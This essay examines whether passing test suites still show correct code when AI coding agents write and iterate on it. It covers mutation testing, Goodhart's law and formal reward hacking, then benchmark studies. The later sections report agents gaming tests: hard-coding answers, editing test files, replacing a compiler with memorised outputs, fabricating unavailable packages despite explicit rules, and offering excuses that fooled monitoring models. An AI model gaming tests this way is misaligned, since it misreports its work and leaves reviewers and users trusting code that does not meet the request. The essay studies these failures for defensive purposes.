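# Do automated tests still measure what engineers intend when AI agents write the code?

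## What a test suite measures and how coding agents use it

Automated tests are small programs that run other programs and check the results. A software team keeps a set of them, called a test suite, with its code and runs it whenever the code changes to check that the program behaves as required. Until recently, people wrote both the code and the tests. Now a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands with little human input, may write the code and often the tests too. It reruns the suite as it works and keeps revising until every test passes. Engineers have long read a passing suite as evidence that a change does what someone asked for. How much evidence it still provides depends on what the tests check.

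### A refund rule and its tests

Suppose a shop has a rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. That sentence is the specification, the statement of what the software should do. A Python function that follows it might look like this:

```python
def refund(amount, approved):
    status = "paid"
    if amount > 500 and not approved:
        status = "held"
    return status
```

A test supplies an input and then states, in an assertion, what must come back:

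```python
def test_large_refund_needs_approval():
    assert refund(800, approved=False) == "held"
```

If the function returns anything else, the test fails. The assertion here is the oracle, the general term for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. A reference program or a person can also be an oracle. Somebody has to know the right answer before a test can check for it, a difficulty that testing researchers call the oracle problem.

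Now take a different suite for the same function:

```python
def test_small_refund():
    assert refund(80, approved=False) == "paid"

def test_approved_refund():
    assert refund(800, approved=True) == "paid"

def test_large_unapproved_refund():
    assert refund(800, approved=False) is not None
```

All three tests pass. They would also pass on a function that paid every refund, because it would always return "paid", which is not None. The last test calls the function with the case that the approval rule is about, but checks only that it returns something. Anyone skimming the test names would wrongly assume that the suite checks the rule.

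### From request to release

Typically, someone requests the rule in a ticket or chat message. A developer or an agent then edits the refund function, adds tests, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that goes to review before it is merged into the main copy of the code. GitHub's *About coding agent* describes this process for the company's own agent, Copilot. Copilot works in a temporary environment where it can explore the code, make changes and run the tests. It then opens the pull request and requests a review from the person who delegated the task.

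A pull request must pass one or more checks, called release gates, before its changes reach users. Some gates are automated. In continuous integration (CI), for example, a server runs the test suite again on a clean machine. Other gates rely on human reviewers. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* explains that a project's owners can block a merge until the automated checks pass or a set number of reviewers approve. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check also counts as met when its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so a change can pass the gate even if a check never ran. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* warns that where a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work cannot supply one, so another reviewer must approve it.

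With the three-test suite above, that reviewer sees a short function, sensibly named tests and a green mark. The reviewer would see the same green mark if the agent had left out the approval rule.

### The agent's loop

Before a reviewer sees the code, the agent has usually run the tests itself, perhaps many times. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent gathers context, takes action and verifies results, repeating the cycle until the task is complete. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again.

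If the refund function does not yet contain the rule and the suite includes the strong test, which expects "held", the first run fails and the output shows the expected and actual values. The agent finds the function, adds the condition and reruns the tests, which now pass. With the weak suite, the first run passes, so the agent has no failure to fix and leaves the function unchanged unless it goes back to the written request.

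Developers of these systems deliberately encourage this way of working. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* described a model trained on real-world coding tasks with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outcomes. One stated aim was for the model to be able to run tests repeatedly until they passed. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* explains the practical benefit, which is that code has already passed the tests when it reaches the engineer. Without the loop, a person has to check everything the agent produces, and engineers learn of errors minutes later from CI, days later from a tester or weeks later from production.

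That saves effort, but it also means that a reviewer learns nothing new from seeing the tests pass, because the agent was set to stop only once they did. The guide advises engineers to give the agent a measurable target, such as all the tests in a named file passing. A requirement like "Large refunds need approval" becomes measurable only once somebody has turned it into a test, so the arrangement depends on how well that test captures the requirement.

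Anthropic also recommends protecting the tests from the agent. For a bug fix, the engineer has the agent write a test that reproduces the bug, confirms that it fails for the expected reason, and saves it to the project's history. The agent then works on the code while a hook (a script that runs automatically at set moments) blocks any edit to the test files. Running a test before changing the code can reveal that the test is too weak. If anyone had run the weak refund test before the rule existed, it would have passed, showing that it didn't check the rule.

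### Gate, feedback and grader

A test suite can do three jobs when agents write the code. As a release gate, it checks whether a finished change can ship, and a wrong pass sends a faulty refund function to customers. As feedback, it runs many times while the agent works and guides the next edit, so a gap in the tests affects the code the agent writes. As a grader, it scores an agent's attempts on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, or supplies the reward in a training run. A wrong pass on a benchmark inflates a published score, and one in training reinforces whatever behaviour produced it. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), an essay on how to constrain agents, also separates checks that give feedback during the work from checks that decide whether the output reaches production. It adds constraints that shape the work before it begins.

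The same tests often serve as both the agent's feedback and the gate. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer who rebuilt an internal dashboard with AI describes running a set of checks during the agent's session and again in CI. The rerun is useful because it confirms the result on clean infrastructure and after the change has been merged with the rest of the code, but it adds no information about the refund rule beyond what the agent's own run provided.

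Tests are therefore divided into visible tests, whose results the agent can see while it works, and held-out tests, which run only afterwards. If the agent sees only the three weak tests and an evaluator later runs the strong one, the strong test is held out, and its result is fresh evidence about the code. Once the agent sees that result and revises the function in response, the test becomes visible, even if its file is still labeled held-out.

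### Coverage and mutation score

Engineers have two common numbers for the strength of a suite. Coverage is the share of code lines or branches that the tests execute, a branch being one of the directions the program can take at a decision such as an `if`. Coverage.py, a measuring tool for Python, can combine the two, and Coverage.py's *FAQ and other help* gives the formula:

coverage = (lines executed + branches taken) / (all lines + all branches)

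The refund function has five lines and two branches, because the `if` can lead either to the "held" line or straight to the return. The first two weak tests never reach the "held" line. They execute four lines and take one branch, so coverage is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 71%. Adding the third test brings it to 7/7, or 100%.

Counting branches as well as lines catches some gaps. A single call with $800 and no approval would execute all five lines but never skip the "held" line, and branch counting would reveal this. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* works through a function with the same structure. But both counts record only that code ran. Assertions are not part of the formula, so the third test gets a full score even though its check is empty.

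Mutation testing looks for what coverage misses. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the suite on every copy. Such a copy is a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills:

mutation score = mutants killed / all non-equivalent mutants

The word "non-equivalent" in the definition from *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) excludes copies that differ in text but not in behaviour. Swapping the two halves of the refund condition would produce such a copy, and no test could kill it. Tools adjust the formula in small ways. According to its documentation, *Mutant states and metrics*, the widely available mutation tool Stryker counts a mutant as detected if it makes the tests time out, and leaves out mutants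 that fail to compile.

Here are five mutants of the refund function, run against the three weak tests.

| Change to the function | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Condition becomes `False` | No refund ever needs approval | Survives |
| `>` becomes `>=` | A refund of exactly $500 needs approval | Survives |
| `>` becomes `<=` | Small refunds need approval, large ones do not | Killed by the small refund |
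| `not approved` becomes `approved` | Approved large refunds are on hold | Killed by the approved refund |
| Function returns empty text | No usable answer | Killed by the small refund |

The suite kills three of the five mutants, so its mutation score is 60% at 100% coverage. One of the two surviving mutants has no approval check at all. If the third test asserts "held" instead of "not None", that mutant dies and the score rises to 80%. Adding a test that checks that an unapproved refund of exactly $500 returns "paid" raises the score to 100%, while coverage stays at 100% throughout.

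Real code contains gaps of this kind. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a file with 100% line coverage and 75% branch coverage that had no unit tests of its own, and 13 of its mutants survived. One large acceptance test of the whole application happened to call the file's functions without checking what they did.

The score still depends on which mutants the tool makes. PIT, a mutation tool for Java, has an operator that forces a condition to be false, which produces the mutant in the first row of the table. PIT's documentation recommends the operator, but it is off by default because, according to the documentation, tests that kill the default mutants would largely kill these too. The refund function is an exception. In a direct Java translation of it, the default operators would produce only the mutants in the other four rows. A team could add the $500 test, leave the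 "not None" assertion unchanged, and get a perfect score on those four mutants without detecting the missing approval check.

Mutation testing takes the existing program as its standard, even if that program is wrong. Suppose the agent misread the request, wrote $5,000 for $500, and then derived its tests from its own code. The tests would check, for example, that a refund of $8,000 without approval returns "held" and one of $5,000 without approval returns "paid". They can reach 100% coverage and kill all five mutants, for a mutation score of 100%, while the shop pays an $800 refund that no manager has seen. The $5,000 test would also fail as soon as somebody corrected the limit. A test that passes on faulty code and fails once the fault is fixed is a fault-enforcing test.

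### How a suite fails its purpose

In both the $5,000 case and the "not None" case, the request contained a rule that no assertion checked. This concern predates coding agents. Mutation testing, which *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) traces to 1978 work by DeMillo and colleagues, exists because a suite can run a program thoroughly and still miss its faults.

A suite can also start out right and drift from its purpose as the code, the requirements or the tests change. Say the shop lowers its limit to $300 and nobody updates the software. Every test still passes, but the suite now checks for a rule the shop has abandoned. This can happen whether or not an agent writes the code. Drift makes failing tests hard to interpret, because someone may have broken the code by accident or changed the behaviour on purpose, in which case the test should change too. An agent that meets a failing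 test must also choose whether to change the code or the test, and *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* cautions that it may choose wrongly. Anthropic's sample instructions include the line "fix the code, not the test". This is good advice for a bug fix, but if someone had updated the code to the $300 limit and left the old test in place, an agent that followed it would restore the old limit.

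Gaming means passing the tests without delivering what was asked. An agent could satisfy the strong refund test with a line that holds unapproved refunds of exactly $800 and pays all others, or it could delete the test. People found similar routes long before agents did, usually to meet a testing target rather than to pass a single test. *Assertion Free Testing* (2004) recounts a story from a friend of a friend about a contractor that showed its client a test for every public method, none of which contained an assertion. Such tests can still reveal a crash. *Test Coverage* (2012) says that people will reach a coverage target if someone sets one, and that low-quality tests make this easy. Salesforce's *Maintaining code quality at agent speed* reports that agents do the same when asked for more coverage, adding assertions that exercise lines without testing the logic.

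So all three failures are older than coding agents, but agents change who is in a position to notice them. A developer who writes a test by hand and watches it fail before writing the code has seen it detect something. Teams that let an agent write the tests must judge what ploeh blog's *Critiquing tests* (2026) describes as tests "we never wrote, and that we never saw fail". The finished file gives them little help. The "not None" assertion in the refund suite could have come from an author who never understood the rule, from a time when the function returned something else, or from an agent that weakened a strong assertion to make the suite pass. Telling these apart requires the file's history and the original request.

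## Why a passing suite proves less when an agent optimises for it

A passing test suite is evidence that code is correct only to the extent that incorrect code would have failed. A developer who writes a function with the request in mind and runs the tests once tests a single version. An agent may try many versions, stopping at the first one that passes, whether or not it is correct. A pass is then weaker evidence, even if nobody has changed the tests. Most of the theory that explains why is older than coding agents and comes from software testing, economics and machine learning.

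### The oracle problem

Wrong code can pass a test suite because somebody has to specify the correct behaviour, and nobody can specify it for every case. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on this difficulty. Barr and colleagues noted that nearly four decades of research had advanced the automatic generation of test inputs, but none of the advances settled what a program should do with those inputs.

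Their definitions start from an imaginary oracle, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer. A real oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right:

sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)

complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

Here *a* is an input together with the program's response. For an unapproved $800 refund, the "not None" test is complete because it accepts the correct response, "held", but unsound because it also accepts the wrong response, "paid". The strong test is both sound and complete for $800, but it does not check $700.

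When no specification or automated check settles what a program should do, the answer has to come from a person, who may know of expectations that nobody wrote down. Unless it asks someone, an agent that writes its own tests has to take the expected answers from the request, the code or its general knowledge of such programs.

### When the test result becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity that matters here is that code which passes its tests is usually right. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which such a regularity can fail. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only a measure M that equals the goal G plus some noise:

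M = G + noise

Picking the cases that score highest on a measure favours those that best meet the goal, but also those that scored well by luck, so the chosen cases turn out worse than their scores indicate. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this happens with every inexact measure. Likewise, the patches (proposed code changes) that pass a test suite will include some that are wrong only in behaviour that no test checks.

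In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score leads to cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Engineers learned to trust test suites on code that people had written to meet a request, and an agent's tenth revision of a failing function may be wrong in ways that such code rarely was. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure directly without improving what it is meant to track, as when a teacher changes grades and nobody learns more, or an engineer loosens an assertion to unblock a release. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. An agent that deletes a failing test because its training rewarded passing results would be another example.

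*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how common extreme differences between the measure and the goal are.

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they trained agents on rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda, linked it to Goodhart's law in 2016: a designer picks an objective that seems closely correlated with the task, and the correlation breaks down under strong optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, then gave a formal definition. They compare a proxy, the reward that the designer can specify, with the true reward. The pair is hackable if some change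 of policy, meaning the agent's way of acting, raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it leaves less of the house clean. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a less clean house. They conclude that a designer can safely leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one detail that the reward includes. A refund suite that checks small payments but omits the approval rule is far from meeting this condition.

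The tests from the agent that misread $500 as $5,000 clearly reverse the correct ranking, because they pass the faulty function and fail the correct one. The "not None" suite gives the correct function the same score as the one that pays everybody. Such a tie does not count as hackable, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the correct function.

If the available policies include every way of mixing actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy between those extremes always exists. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers have to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They also call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversals that an agent would be unlikely to discover, and they warn that hackability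 is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore shows that a test suite can mislead, but not how often it will.

### One hundred tasks

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 correctly, and those patches pass the test suite. It cannot solve the other 40, and each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing.

With one try per task, 4 wrong patches pass. Of the 64 passing patches, 60 are right, or 94%.

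Now let the agent make up to ten independent tries on each unsolved task, stopping when the tests pass. The chance that at least one of ten wrong patches gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so about 26 of the 40 tasks end with a wrong patch that passes. Of 86 passing patches, 60 are right, or 70%.

The suite still stops 90% of wrong patches, but the share of passing patches that are wrong has risen from 6% to 30%. The second figure is the one that matters to a reviewer who sees that the tests have passed. The agent doesn't need to know that the tests are weak or intend to cheat. It only has to follow the instruction to continue until they pass. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise notes that reward hacking in general often consists of optimising the objective exactly as the designers specified it.

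Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models generate many solutions to short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran much larger test sets on the accepted solutions. A higher share of the weaker models' accepted solutions failed the larger sets. One problem, for instance, was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

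When a wrong solution passes the original tests, more attempts don't help, because those tests can't distinguish it from a correct one. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing solutions are, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many attempts it gets. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted solutions that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

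### More tries also find more right patches

The 100-task calculation assumes that 40 tasks are impossible, so extra attempts can only do harm. This assumption is unfair to agents because many real tasks are merely difficult. An agent may solve on its fourth attempt a task it failed on its first, but without tests it would not know to keep trying.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Suppose each try at a task is right with probability *p*, and the tests accept a right patch with probability *τ* and a wrong one with probability *f*. After up to *N* independent tries, the chance of ending with a right patch is

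S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p)

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all. The result never falls as *N* grows, which supports the defence of repeated attempts. But it levels off at *a/s*, the share of passing patches that are right for that task. If the tests accept any wrong patches, that limit is below 100%.

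The appendix by Stroebl and colleagues reports measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on HumanEval. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy, which the model solved in 87% of tries, and 42% as hard, which it solved in 13%. The tests accepted every right solution and 25% of the wrong ones. For 100 such tasks, the formula gives 56 right and 11 wrong passing solutions after one try, and 71 right and 28 wrong after ten. The extra tries add more wrong solutions than right ones, and the share of passing solutions that are right drops from 84% to 72%.

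Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. A developer who reads every line may welcome the 15, but a team that releases whatever passes also ships the 17. In the HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues varied the harm of a wrong solution relative to the benefit of a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero. When it was low, the best number varied widely, and some models could make many more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains.

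### When code and tests share a mistake

If the agent again gets one try per task, but the suite accepts half of all wrong patches, 20 of the 40 unsolved tasks end with a wrong patch that passes. Of the 80 passing patches, 60 are correct, or 75%. That share is almost as low as it was after ten attempts against the stricter suite.

A suite can be this weak without being small. Suppose each test has an independent 20% chance of catching a given wrong patch. Ten tests together miss 11% of wrong patches, and twenty miss 1%. Then suppose half of the wrong patches come from a misreading of the request that the tests share, like the $5,000 limit. No test catches those. With *n* tests, the false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, is

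0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

which is 55% for ten tests, 51% for twenty, and never below 50%. Halving the share of common misreadings, with only ten tests, would bring it down to 33%. Further tests from the same source help against slips in the code and do nothing about the misreading.

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the system goes by majority vote, which assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. As Jack Ganssle recounts on his blog about embedded systems, 27 programmers each wrote a version from common requirements, and each version went through a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the experimenters rejected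 independence at the 99% confidence level for that one problem. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N-version programming has returned now that language models make extra versions cheap. An assertion is effectively a second version of the program for a single input, so it can contain the same mistake as the code it tests. Code and tests that one agent writes in one session have more in common than programs by 27 people.

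*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five language models, using faulty programs the models had written for three benchmarks. Tests that the models generated after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests generated independently of it. Both figures are low partly because the experimenters kept the faults that were hardest to detect. The gap between the figures is the evidence of shared error, which in some cases takes the form of fault-enforcing tests. But even the independent tests missed three faults in four, so hiding the code from the test writer removes only part of the problem, because a model can misread the same sentence both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests.

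### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 100-task calculation assumes that tries are independent, but real tries resemble one another. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates for individual problems imply 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of them. Similarity between tries also limits false passes. If the agent repeated its first patch on every try, the number of wrong patches that pass the suite would fall from 26 back to 4.

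Besides resampling, coding agents read the error output and revise their code, which Stroebl and colleagues did not test. An error message that shows the expected value can help an agent find the missing rule, which increases the number of correct patches. But the agent may instead add a line that returns that value for that input alone, which raises the false-pass rate with every round of feedback.

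The calculation also assumes that the test suite doesn't change. An agent with permission to edit the tests can weaken them as it works, and a reviewer can make them stricter by adding a missing case. The HumanEval and MBPP results used tests written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues expected that tests written by models would also reject some correct code.

The 10% and 50% rates depend on the agent, the suite and the kind of task, so theory can't predict them. Finding them takes experiments that compare how often code passes the tests with how often it meets the request. The benchmark SpecBench is designed to measure that gap.

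## Experiments on whether agents satisfy the tests or the request

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, and compared each program's results on two test suites. (The full task list has 31 entries.) For each program, the agent received a written specification and a visible suite, averaging 59 tests, that checked one feature at a time. After the agent finished, a held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, checked the same features in combination.

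One task is a database that answers queries in the language SQL. Some visible tests join two tables, others group rows, and others filter the groups. A held-out test might do all three in a single query. The benchmark's measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent whose database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join.

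The paper's term for the difference between the visible and held-out pass rates is the "reward hacking gap". A correct program would have a gap of zero, because each specification states that the features have to work together and a reference program passes both suites. In terms of Skalse and colleagues' definition, the visible pass rate is the proxy and the held-out pass rate is the true reward.

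The four researchers made about 2,000 runs, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. All four work at the company Weco AI, and three of them also developed AIDE, one of the search methods compared.

### Program size, model strength and longer searches

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

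Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide, though, as the fitted line accounts for 21% of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

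The paper's explanation is that features can interact in far more ways than single-feature tests cover. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. But the visible test suites also barely grew with program length. The shortest tasks had 53 visible tests on average and the longest had 54, although the reference programs for the longest tasks were about nine times as long. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from having fewer tests per line of code rather than from a change in agents' behavior.

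Stronger models had smaller gaps, with strength measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Even the strongest still had some gap.

Longer searches did not close the gap either. In these experiments, an outer program repeatedly prompts the agent for a new version. AIDE branches out from the versions with the best visible scores. Linear repeatedly revises a single version, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far. Typical gaps stayed above zero throughout, and under AIDE and Linear they rose late in the search. The largest gaps often grew as well.

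An earlier study by the same team, attached as an appendix, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved in realistic use. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points.

The most blatant case came when Codex was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones, because it could not compile anything. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table because it scored higher on the visible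 tests, and a team that judged the work by those tests would have done the same.

### Gaming and falling short

An agent can produce a large gap by gaming the tests or simply by doing the best it can. Nobody would write a table of memorised test outputs unless there were tests to pass, so that program games the tests. Separate code for each SQL feature may just be the agent's best attempt, since an inexperienced programmer might write it even without tests.

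Zhao and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploits from other failures. They write that the database failure is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking", and when they sorted the programs by type, deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures were features that did not work together or edge cases that the agent had missed. They still call the whole gap reward hacking because, they argue, the agent has optimised the visible score beyond its real compliance with the specification.

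When every agent passes almost all the visible tests, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates nearly equals the held-out failure rate. The held-out tests are harder, and weaker models fail more hard tests, so weaker models would have larger gaps even if no agent gamed the tests. The gap can also miss bad work, because a program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero.

One experiment helps separate the two explanations. Adding tests of feature combinations to the visible suite should shrink the gap if agents neglect those combinations only because no visible test covers them, but not if the combinations are too hard for them. On the SQL database the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Zhao and colleagues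 conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the feedback, and can backfire when the task is too difficult.

A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, outside the benchmark, passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nobody had tuned the compiler to these tests, so the 14.5-point gap could not have come from gaming them. Nearly all of it came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The test suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs.

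Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that reward hacking affects supervised work too, but it also shows that a gap can appear when nobody has optimised for the visible tests. For this task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid code, which is a separate requirement rather than a combination of the visible features. Another 150 came from the suite that the compiler already passed in full, which probably kept its gap down. AIDE's agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so a difference in difficulty between the suites is unlikely to explain everything. The figures alone cannot show how much of the rest is gaming.

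Determining whether an agent satisfied the request or only the tests requires reading its code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EvilGenie* for agents working on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents could open and edit the visible test files, which made the tests easy to game. The researchers held out up to ten tests per problem. They reviewed a solution by hand if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, if the agent had edited the test files, or if a language model judge flagged the code.

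On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear cases of gaming the tests were rare. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its solutions, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1%. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the test script once, apparently to fix what it took to be an input/output problem. The edit also removed the time limit, so the study counted it as reward hacking, even though the program was correct and also passed the original script. The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On those, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

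Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the sound problems. Such a program might solve small cases correctly and return a fixed answer for large ones. They class this as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, and acknowledge that it could be the best effort of an agent that cannot solve the problem.

Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. A review identified the causes of these failures.

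| Cause | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Honest attempt, too slow | 3 |
| Honest attempt, missed an edge case | 1 |

Five of the seven reward hacks were on the nine problems with faulty tests. On the sound problems, only two of the nine solutions in this group were reward hacks, so failing the held-out tests there more often meant an incomplete or honest attempt than gaming. The held-out tests also missed some bad work, since three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test.

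These small numbers come from short contest programs with a ten-minute limit, and they are little evidence about a 50,000-line compiler. The three agents ran on models from 2025. A May 2026 revision added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler common set-up. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in gaming over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They could not rule out that the gaming had moved to harder problems. They are affiliated with MIT and a research fellowship programme, so unlike the team at Weco AI they had no product in the comparison.

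### When no honest solution exists

Researchers can rule out incompetence as an explanation by setting tasks that no program can pass without violating the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the specification. In the refund example, the changed strong test might expect "paid" for an unapproved $800 refund, although the rule requires "held". A second version of each task keeps the correct assertion and adds a contradictory one, so the same call has to return both values.

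The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. An honest agent scores zero, because passing requires breaking the specification or changing the tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore call the pass rate the cheating rate. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where the agent fixes real open-source projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems that EvilGenie also uses.

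ImpossibleBench tested eight models, all released by 2025. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered test.

Models cheated in four ways: they edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, counted calls so that the same input could produce different answers, or returned objects that count as equal to anything. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the test files read-only prevents the editing but leaves the other three methods available.

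More capable models generally cheated more, the reverse of the SpecBench trend, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. If models cheated because they were incompetent, we would expect the opposite in both cases. The two benchmarks' results are compatible because a stronger model is better both at making database features work together and at getting code past a contradictory test. A small held-out gap therefore doesn't show that a model will behave well when the tests are wrong.

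These cases may not all be cheating. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the recorded cases the agent corrected a wrong test, which a developer might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match an altered test and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older settings would continue to work. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems and 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

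Carlini works at Anthropic, which provided computing resources and funding. Google and OpenAI also helped fund the work, so all three companies had an interest in the subject, and two of them had models in the test.

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a study from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) also gave agents impossible tasks, but the job was to set up a project so that its tests could run. Each project needed a software package that the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests.

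Agents nearly always fabricated the package. In a simple agent that Matter built for the study, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each did so in 16 of 16 runs. In an earlier comparison, agents fabricated the package in all 24 impossible runs, whether they were asked to make the tests pass or to report whether the tests passed. Two existing set-up tools, Repo2Run and SetupX, mostly recorded such runs as successes. Repo2Run checks only that the tests load, not that they pass.

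Developers often write stand-ins for services that they cannot reach during testing, and the baseline instructions did not forbid this. The 16 out of 16 result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about the agents' honesty. It shows that an imitation of a working installation could pass the tests. Matter inferred fabrication from the test result and checked only some of the agents' logs.

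When Matter added an explicit rule against stand-ins to SetupX's prompt, Qwen3.5-Plus still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. In some of those runs, it quoted the rule and then created the package anyway, in one case describing this as "the expected environment setup".

### Instructions and a way to stop

The wording of the instructions greatly changed these rates. Zhong and colleagues tested two prompts on contest problems with contradictory tests, and both prohibited changes to the tests. The first asked the model to implement the specification and pass all tests, while the second told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the second prompt, the cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from above 85% to 33% for o3. On SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

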